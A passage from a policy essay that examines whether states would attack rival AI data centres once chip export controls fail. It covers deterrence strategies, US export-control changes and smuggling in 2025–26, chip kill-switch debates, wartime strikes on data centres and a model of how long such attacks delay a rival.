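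"Countering" Chinese progress could mean anything from tighter chip controls to sabotage, so the exercise is weak evidence about attacks. It is better evidence that informed people given the same facts can recommend opposite policies because they disagree about what AGI would do. The participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last, which suggests they were uncertain about the belief that mattered most.

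RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, many of them on other dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants, among them senior government officials, analysts and technical specialists, faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. These exercises may show how officials would handle an AI crisis, but they did not test whether the United States would attack a Chinese training cluster.

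If beliefs matter this much, what experts tell governments could make an attack more or less likely. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but that convincing them could make them more willing to use force. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is already nervous. He admits that the US government has limited influence over the message, since AI companies attract investment by making large promises.

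### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups the possible precautions into three strategies. The first, "protect and preempt", makes an attack less likely to succeed. A government can conceal data centres, harden them, spread work among more sites and prepare to replace what it loses. This is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also includes attacks on the rival's offensive forces before the rival can use them, which would create some of the danger the strategy is meant to prevent.

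Protecting data centres deters attacks only if attempting one has a downside for the attacker. A missile strike is expensive, and responsibility for it is hard to deny, but a cyber operation may need so little money and so few people that a government will try it even when it expects to fail. Good defences might then reduce the damage from sabotage without reducing the number of attempts.

The second strategy, "threaten and respond", is to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Nuclear weapons probably discourage a large strike on American or Chinese data centres, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. A threat to answer minor sabotage with nuclear weapons is less believable. Retaliating against the attacker's own AI industry may also be too weak a punishment, since a country losing the race might gladly accept damage to both sides' projects. If an attacker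 expects not to be identified, the threat of punishment may not deter it, though attacks small enough to hide will usually do less harm.

Under the third strategy, "reassure and reward", a government tries to make peace more attractive to its rival. It could open some of its work to inspection, share technology or offer benefits that last only while the rival behaves well. Mueller warns that a reputation changes slowly and that suspicious governments pay more attention to actions than to words. Sharing technology would also conflict with compute denial.

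Protecting data centres also conflicts with the MAIM proposal to leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Mueller therefore favours measures that do little harm to the other strategies, such as improving ways to identify an attacker and adding spare capacity to keep the AI industry running after a disruption.

In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller developed this preference into AGI Rideout, a strategy modelled on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many choices open as possible afterwards, whoever reaches it first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

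Rideout could make the United States less likely to attack as well as less likely to be attacked. If the country could withstand whatever a Chinese AGI made possible, it would lose less by reaching AGI second and have less reason to bomb a Chinese cluster. But Washington would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented yet, and leaders who expected AGI to be decisive within weeks might have little confidence in those preparations.

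### A worked example

A simple rule brings these arguments together. A government attacks if its chance of success (p), multiplied by the loss it would avert (L), exceeds the expected cost (C):

p × L > C

These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose American leaders think their country would lose 100 points if China caught up in AI. L is 100 multiplied by the chance that China would catch up without an attack. C is the price of the operation plus the chance of serious retaliation multiplied by the damage from that retaliation, here 80 points.

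| Situation | Chance China catches up | L | p | p × L | C | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls work | 20% | 20 | 60% | 12 | 30 | No |
| Controls fail, clusters concentrated | 70% | 70 | 50% | 35 | 30 | Yes |
| Controls fail, clusters dispersed | 70% | 70 | 20% | 14 | 45 | No |

When the controls work, China is unlikely to catch up, so an attack would prevent little. It would have a fairly good chance of success because China would struggle to replace the chips. The attacker's expected loss is 30 points, which includes 2 for the operation itself and reflects a 35 per cent chance of provoking retaliation.

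If controls fail, the loss L rises from 20 to 70. The chance of success falls slightly because China can now buy or make replacements, but the rise in L outweighs this and the attack passes the test. This is the fallback claim expressed in numbers. If China then spreads its chips among many sites, the attacker will miss some of them, and the chance of success falls to 20 per cent. C rises to 45, because the larger operation accounts for 5 points of this and has a 50 per cent chance of provoking retaliation. The attack then fails the test.

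The result depends heavily on the 100 points assigned to the harm from a Chinese success, which represent a belief about AGI. A president facing concentrated clusters and failed controls would attack if that harm seemed greater than about 86 points. The threshold is 250 with working controls and about 321 with dispersed clusters. A president who put the harm at 300 would attack while the controls were working, and one who put it at 80 would not attack even after they had failed.

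Fearon's argument would change both sides of the calculation. If nuclear weapons limited the harm to 50 points, the attack in the second row would be worth only 17.5 points. A 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 3,000 points would add 30 to C, enough to rule out the attack even if the harm stayed at the original 100 points.

The table's figures also apply only if a successful attack removes the danger. If the attack only delayed China and averted half the loss, it would again be worth 17.5 points and fail the test. Researchers modelled such delays in 2026.

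Sabotage with only a 10 per cent chance of success and an expected downside of 1 point, however, would be worthwhile even when the controls worked, because its expected benefit would be 2 points (a tenth of 20). A government that believed the downside was this small would have no reason to wait for the controls to fail.

An attack that passes the test may still not be the best option. In the second row, the attack has benefits worth 35 points and drawbacks worth 30, a net gain of 5. If negotiations had a 30 per cent chance of averting the same loss and drawbacks worth 5 points, their net gain would be 16. The fallback claim holds only if an attack is better than the other available options, as well as better than doing nothing.

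Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes several of those options in his chapter of the RAND collection. He wants countries to agree on safety and security standards for AI and enforce them with escalating penalties. Access to advanced chips would depend on compliance, and suppliers might be able to switch off chips remotely if a country broke the rules. Tariffs, financial restrictions, visa bans and full trade embargoes could follow. A coalition would threaten military action only if an AI system posed a clear and imminent threat to international security.

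Brundage distinguishes such a threat of force from a pre-emptive strike because the target would have violated a defined standard. Obtaining chips despite American export rules would not by itself violate that standard. Even if a country did violate it, his plan includes a long list of economic penalties to try after withholding chips and before threatening force.

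## 2025 and 2026: what Washington did as the controls leaked and were loosened

In 2025 and 2026, smugglers took restricted chips to China, Chinese companies rented more of them abroad, Chinese factories increased their output, and Washington twice loosened its own rules. These events gave the United States several chances to attack Chinese data centres, so its responses are the closest available test of the claim that attack is a government's next option once chip controls fail.

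### Two years of reversals

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to stop chips leaking to China through third countries. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Close allies could have bought them fairly freely, most other countries could have bought only limited quantities, and licences for China would still have been denied by default. The rule also restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, thought the earlier limits on China had done little in practice. Dealers had re-exported restricted Nvidia chips to China from countries where the chips were legal, and chipmakers had lawfully shipped China over a million chips designed to fall just within the rules.

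In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the announcement gave few details of its replacement. The Commerce Department did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026.

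Washington changed its mind faster about the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for China after the October 2023 rule. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which halted sales. In July the department agreed to grant licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese exports of rare earth magnets. The exchange suggests that officials did not see every chip sold to China as an intolerable danger. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

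In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 by the Commerce Department's measure. This time the government was to receive 25 per cent of the revenue, according to IBS Electronics, a components supplier. The licensing rule of January 2026 put the decision into effect. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could let up to a million chips into China, which together would have about four times the computing power that Chinese factories could produce that year.

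By the end of May 2026 Washington had granted licences and cleared about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but investingLive (2026) reported that Nvidia had delivered none because Chinese regulators had yet to approve the purchases. During those months Beijing, rather than Washington, kept H200s out of China, while directing support to domestic chipmakers.

On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters that a company with headquarters in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if a foreign subsidiary receives them. A spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said the guidance only clarified requirements that dated from 2023, though many exporters had evidently understood them differently. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* attributes the loophole to the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule, and says it was unclear how many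 chips had been exported through it in the following year. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

In July lawmakers sought to go further by adding three bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the proposed curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act would require companies to check where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to copy American limits on chipmaking machines. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for stronger restrictions for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not yet settled the defence bill's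 final text.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Estimates of smuggling come mostly from organisations with an interest in the subject. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's research centre, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). The world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 needed a fifth of 1.5 gigawatts. Even half that 1.5 gigawatts would be enough for a competitive cluster if one developer could gather the chips.

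Much of the attention in 2026 went to Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records found by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, its figure was 50,000 too low. The imports don't prove that the chips went on to China, and the Malaysian government was still investigating whether they had in November 2026.

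The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore's police in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over, and its criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had complained that Commerce was late to restrict shipments to the company. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that Trump said he understood both sides. His tolerance of slow enforcement to protect a trade truce suggests that he was far from ordering sabotage.

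In March 2026 prosecutors brought a larger case, charging three people with illegally transferring American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency summarising an NBC report. Such cases may deter other smugglers, but they have not stopped the trade. In November *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported purchases by institutions that Washington had specifically barred.

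### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that rent chips abroad don't need to smuggle them. When the diffusion rule appeared, SemiAnalysis wrote that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had unrestricted access to chips outside China through cloud companies, and that developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia alone. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described rental as one of the easiest ways around the controls. By November, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover it.

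The Commerce Department then issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it.

The rule applies to the chips wherever they are. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 Nvidia H100s, and linked data centres count as one. An owner who buys chips for another purpose and later rents them to such a company needs a licence too. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence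 by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal can be contested, so data centre owners may resist. Even so, companies immediately began delaying or cancelling cloud business, and SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of it by early December, AIAIAI.FYI reports.

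According to Gear Live, critics of such rules argue that governments can relocate demand for compute but can't remove it. SemiAnalysis similarly expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and use foreign data centres to run them for customers. That would leave Washington with less legal influence over the clusters that worry it most. It can threaten to cut off a Malaysian data centre owner's supply of future chips, but that threat matters little to a Chinese owner who buys domestic chips. The clusters would also be in China, where people who write about strikes imagine them.

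Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two governments had held talks on AI in September.

### Chips made in China

SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, could process about 45,000 advanced wafers (silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month by the end of 2025, an estimate it called conservative. It expected 60,000 a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need no more than 20,000 a month to modestly expand production of its Ascend AI chips, so SMIC's capacity would soon stop being the main constraint. In the meantime, Huawei was using a stock of chip components that TSMC had made.

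These are large numbers of rather weak chips, so although China was replacing American chips in 2026, it could not yet replace them one for one. The Institute for Progress estimated that a million H200s would have four times the computing power of China's output that year, which makes that output equivalent to about 250,000 H200s.

Washington restricted chip exports to China, then loosened the controls to allow sales of the H200. One argument for the sales was that Chinese developers who could buy American chips would keep using them. The Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that the sales policy was changing China's drive to supply itself. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports that Beijing had already ordered new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, and argues that American restrictions had encouraged investment in China's chip industry. On that account,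 China would have switched to domestic chips whether or not Washington sold it American ones.

The other remedy was to make production harder. The November rule leaves chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unvetted designer is not a restricted AI chip, and the MATCH Act would reduce China's supply of foreign chipmaking machines. Because Washington could still withhold machines, these years did not test the fallback claim in the case that favours it most, where the rival's whole supply chain is domestic.

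### Distillation and better algorithms

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Its model gains some of the stronger model's ability with much less compute than the original developer used.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an American model. He also said it had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers reached through Thailand. No court or other body has ruled on the accusation, according to Gear Live. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

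Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it in talks as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters, for its November article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Washington responded publicly with accusations and talks. Chip rules do little to prevent distillation because a company can distil a model over an ordinary internet connection.

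Progress in algorithms may matter even more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that such progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

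That figure can be compared with the new limit on rentals, which lets a data centre provide at most 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that 16 H100s perform about 10²² operations in a week. At that rate, 760 would need about four years to perform 10²⁶. This makes the limit look strict, but better algorithms would shorten the time needed. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. After one such year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight months.

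The same arithmetic makes smuggling look more serious. If the 17,544 chips that Megaspeed imported in one month were no faster than H100s, they could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine weeks. A developer also needs compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, which is why Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Denying chips to a rival can slow its discoveries, but it does less to stop the rival from using those it already has.

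In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest publicly released American models, and American laboratories had better models they had not released. A lead of months was much smaller than Sullivan wanted in 2022. The controls had eroded badly, but because some lead remained, they had perhaps not failed.

### Open responses and secret ones

Washington responded to leaks with prosecutions and new rules, and to Chinese objections with bargaining. It sometimes made the problem worse by allowing sales of better chips. This counts against the fallback claim as a prediction of what governments will do. Officials had many other measures to try after the first ones disappointed them, and they did not use all of these at full strength.

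We can learn much from Washington's public actions in 2025 and 2026 about whether it adopted attack as a declared policy, but almost nothing about whether its agencies tried sabotage in secret. A government that damaged a Chinese training run would have strong reasons to hide it, and a victim that knew the truth might also keep quiet to avoid looking weak. Stuxnet became public only because the malware spread beyond its target and researchers analysed it.

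A defender of the claim could also reply that it has not yet had a real test. The Trump administration valued its trade truce with China, American companies still led, and nobody in office had to choose between an attack and a Chinese superintelligence. Partial failure of the controls did not lead to a policy of attack, but a government might act differently if it thought its lead was gone.

### Checking where a chip is

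Several proposals would extend American control over chips after they are sold. The mildest is a location check, in which a secure server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) explains.

Beijing, for example, is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, and light needs about 30 milliseconds to travel there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because ordinary network delays could cause it, but it gives inspectors a reason to look. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that the method would show roughly which country a chip was in, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it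 could be accurate to about 50 miles. Fist thought even knowing the country would be a great improvement, since the Bureau of Industry and Security had no idea which exported chips to investigate first.

The Chip Security Act would make some check on chips' location compulsory within a year of becoming law, though not necessarily one that uses signals from the chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the version that a House committee passed in March, Laiba Rehman (2026) points out that periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement, and objects that an operator who knew when inspectors were coming could move the evidence. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said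 Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A location check helps officials find a smuggler or refuse a buyer's next order. The chip keeps working wherever it is, so the check remains a tool of trade enforcement.

### Switching chips off from abroad

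Foster has wanted more than that since May 2025, when he proposed that unlicensed chips should be unable to start. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced chips, with a system to verify the licence before a chip could connect. The Chip Security Act deliberately stops short of this, stating that it should not be read as requiring a "kill switch", a feature for disabling a chip remotely, or a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft postpones other intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until officials have studied them.

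The difference matters because export controls withhold goods, while a remote shut-off would disable chips that a buyer had already paid for and installed, perhaps in the buyer's own country. Using one to stop ten thousand chips in the middle of a training run would be sabotage, even if Washington did it to American-designed chips, because the developer would suffer much the same loss as from a successful cyberattack.

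A shut-off could look more like a trade control if the buyer agreed to it in advance. A buyer who accepts a licence that expires on published conditions has something like a software subscription, and can plan for its end. A hidden switch, or a public one that a president used for some new reason in a crisis, would be much closer to malware planted before the sale. Smuggled chips are harder to classify because their users never agreed to any terms but had no right to the chips either. A chip that won't start in the wrong country resembles a stolen phone that its maker has locked, while a command that halts a working cluster resembles an attack, even if the same feature makes both possible.

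Brundage's plan for enforcing safety standards includes shutting off chips remotely, and ASML can reportedly do the same to its machines in Taiwan. Such a feature would change the fallback claim, because a government could send a command instead of preparing an operation against a foreign data centre. Officials might be tempted to use such an easy attack long before they ran out of new rules to try.

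Nvidia opposes both tracking and shut-off requirements. It points out in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that hospitals use its chips in scanners and that air traffic systems depend on them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company called built-in controls a gift to hackers, since anyone who learned to use the switch could also disable the chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the danger is real, and American data centres would face it too if their chips had the same feature.

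Nvidia was also trying to reassure China. On 31 July 2025, within weeks of Washington's decision to release the H20, China's cyber regulator summoned the company over what it called "serious security issues". According to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Foster had told Reuters that May that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips, a weaker claim than saying that anyone could use it to turn them off. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door (a hidden means of access or control).

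An American shut-off requirement would confirm the fear behind the regulator's complaint, whether or not the regulator believed the complaint itself. Washington could disable only the chips China kept buying, and Beijing was already steering state-linked buyers towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

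## 2026: what attacks on data centres achieve

When critics and defenders of MAIM debated it in 2025, there was no clear case of a state bombing a major cloud company's data centres. Iran bombed some in March 2026, and by October Ukraine and Russia were attacking each other's data centres. These attacks show how badly a few drones or missiles can damage a site and how long repairs take. They are weaker evidence on whether such attacks could hold back a rival's AI, which a quantitative model addresses more directly.

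### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, which responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing provider. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

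AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are separate enough for one to fail while the others keep running. The UAE region has three zones, and the attack knocked out two at once. People in the UAE could not use some banking and food delivery apps, and the data centres were still not working normally on 11 March. In April a further disruption hit a second zone in Bahrain and took that whole region offline. At the end of the month, the company expected repairs in both countries to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*.

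Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain had spread across more zones than the system's spare capacity could cover. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 but gave no date for restoring service.

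Attacks after the first wave of drones may have contributed to the long outage. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said on 2 April that it had hit Amazon's site in Bahrain and a data centre in Dubai belonging to Oracle, another American company. On 21 July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Amazon and the American and Bahraini governments had not responded to the July claim when Euronews (2026) reported it. The outage is therefore evidence of what repeated attacks can do during a war, and a single raid might have done less.

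Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its data centres. Most restarted their operations in other regions from backups or data they could still reach, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Iran's attacks disabled an AWS region but did not noticeably slow Amazon. AWS's revenue reached a record in the quarter after the first attacks, and Amazon planned capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

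An AI developer that lost its training cluster could also restart from a saved copy of its model, but it would struggle to find another cluster. While a bank can usually get the modest number of ordinary servers it needs from a large cloud company, a frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in one place, and in 2026 very few companies had that many to spare.

### Why Iran attacked them

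Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the data centres to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. In April the Guard said it was retaliating. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) quotes it as saying its response to the killing of Iranians would aim at "disabling the terror machine".

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, suggests that Iran wanted to frighten foreign investors away from the Gulf states and hurt American technology companies, on which the US stock market depends. Iran may also have hoped to disrupt military computing, or at least learn something about it, and to make ordinary people feel the war when their payments stopped working. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the United States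 or Israel used these sites for military work. Three weeks into the war, The Intercept (2026) reported that it was still unknown whether the attacks had hindered any army's use of AI or cloud services.

None of these motives involves slowing a rival's AI research. Iran hit commercial cloud sites, not training clusters, and it was already at war with the country whose companies owned them. The case therefore shows that a state under attack will bomb data centres, but not that a state at peace would do so for fear of the AI a rival was about to build.

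Attacks on data centres matter for decisions about where to build clusters. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that physical protection is expensive and may not withstand sustained attacks by cheap drones, and that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's safety. An American cluster in the Gulf, unlike one in Texas, would be within range of a state that has already attacked American data centres.

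### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict binds both sides, whoever started it. It treats every object as either civilian or a military objective, and forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and damaging it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

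Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to the March attacks. Most data centres are not military by nature, so the answer depends on whether armed forces use the site or will use it. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the military. There was no public evidence that the sites in the UAE and Bahrain did. The United States also generally requires its cloud contractors to keep military data on American soil or on US bases.

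An attacker in doubt about whether an object is civilian must normally presume that it is. The attacker must also decide this before the attack, so bombing a data centre to find out what it was used for, as Iranian state media seemed to describe, would be unlawful. Just Security concludes that Iran broke the rule against attacking civilian objects if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to be put to one.

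Even if the data centres Iran attacked were in military use, the attacks would be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about what counts as harm in a building that soldiers and civilians share. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they would not count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross would. Under either approach, an attacker must consider foreseeable injuries and physical damage elsewhere, such as harm to patients when a hospital loses its records, but need not count inconvenience. According to Just Security, too few facts were public for a definitive judgment.

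Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They think the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes and that the law generally prohibits bombing data centres, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building. They also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, so both sides were targeting data centres within a week of the war's outbreak. They had too little information to judge the Tehran bombings but think these may also have been unlawful.

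Even during a war, a training cluster would not easily meet this test. A data centre must be in military use now or have such a use planned, and the advantage of attacking it cannot be speculative. As Just Security explains, it does not qualify merely because somebody once used it to train a system that an army later deployed. A cluster that was updating an army's targeting software during the fighting would probably qualify, but one training a general-purpose model that the army might adopt next year probably would not. All these rules concern how states fight, and a separate body of law governs whether they may start a war over a cluster.

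### Ukraine, Russia and the "AI race"

Later in 2026, attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine were closer to those strategists had imagined. Russian forces began to hit data centres in Ukraine in mid-September, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). On 9 October a Ukrainian drone maker said its drones had disabled several modules of the largest data centre of the Russian technology company Yandex. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that ten days later a Russian missile destroyed a data centre owned by a Ukrainian telecommunications company, which said it could not restore the site.

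By 22 October, Ukrainian drones had hit three Russian data centres. News organisations presented the strikes as attacks on Russian AI, as in CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026). The headline of Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) quotes an estimate of their effect.

That estimate calls for some caution. The Yandex site had a design capacity of 63 megawatts, while the computing equipment at the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks can draw more than 1,000. Russia was already far behind the United States and China. But when a country has only a few large data centres, each one it loses is a bigger share of its compute, so these attacks may have set Russia back more than a similar number would set back either of the leaders.

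Ukraine bombed Russian infrastructure because Russia had invaded, not because chip export controls had failed. The attacks on Russian data centres therefore only superficially resemble the proposed fallback, although they came four years after Western governments began restricting chip exports to Russia in 2022. Ukraine was also already at war with a nuclear power, and the prospect of such a war would deter most governments from a similar attack.

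### A model of the delay

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long kinetic attacks on compute, the only kind it covers, would hold back the United States or China. Its central measure is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.

The model starts with the effective compute a country would need to reach a milestone, such as superintelligence or an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. It then projects each country's future compute and adds an estimate of how quickly that compute will lead to better algorithms. Finally, it removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the country reaches the milestone. The milestones and the estimate of algorithmic progress come from the group behind *AI 2027*, so doubts about that group's forecasts apply to these results too.

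It considers attacks of three sizes:

- A minimal attack hits either a country's largest data centres or the supply chain that makes AI chips, but not both.
- A medium attack hits both at once.
- A maximal attack destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute, then keeps destroying 90 per cent of whatever it adds each month.

Attacking only the data centres achieves little, because new chips soon make up for most of the loss even when the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the existing compute. At their most effective, attacks on the supply chain alone delay the country nearly ten times as long as attacks on data centres do, but they become less effective as the country installs the chips it needs. The longest delay from a medium attack is not much greater, though such an attack remains effective for longer. The maximal attack works much better than the others because it also destroys the replacement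 chips.

The model suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. No version of the model produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. The author concludes that kinetic attacks can postpone a rival's success but not prevent it, and that relying on them for a permanent stalemate would be very risky and counterproductive. This supports the modest version of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja defended, but not the claim that malfunction is "assured".

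### Why destroyed compute comes back

Simple arithmetic shows why destroying 90 per cent of a country's chips has so little effect. Suppose its compute doubles every *T* months, and call today's level 1. After *t* months it was going to have 2^(*t*/*T*). An attack now destroys a fraction *f* of today's compute, but every chip the country had planned to add still arrives on time. It will then have

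2^(*t*/*T*) − *f*

The amount of compute lost stays the same while the total keeps growing, so the country returns to its old level after *T* × log₂(1 + *f*) months, where *T* is the number of months compute takes to double and *f* is the fraction destroyed. (The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1.) If compute doubles every 10 months and the attack destroys 90 per cent of it, recovery takes 10 × log₂(1.9), or about 9 months.

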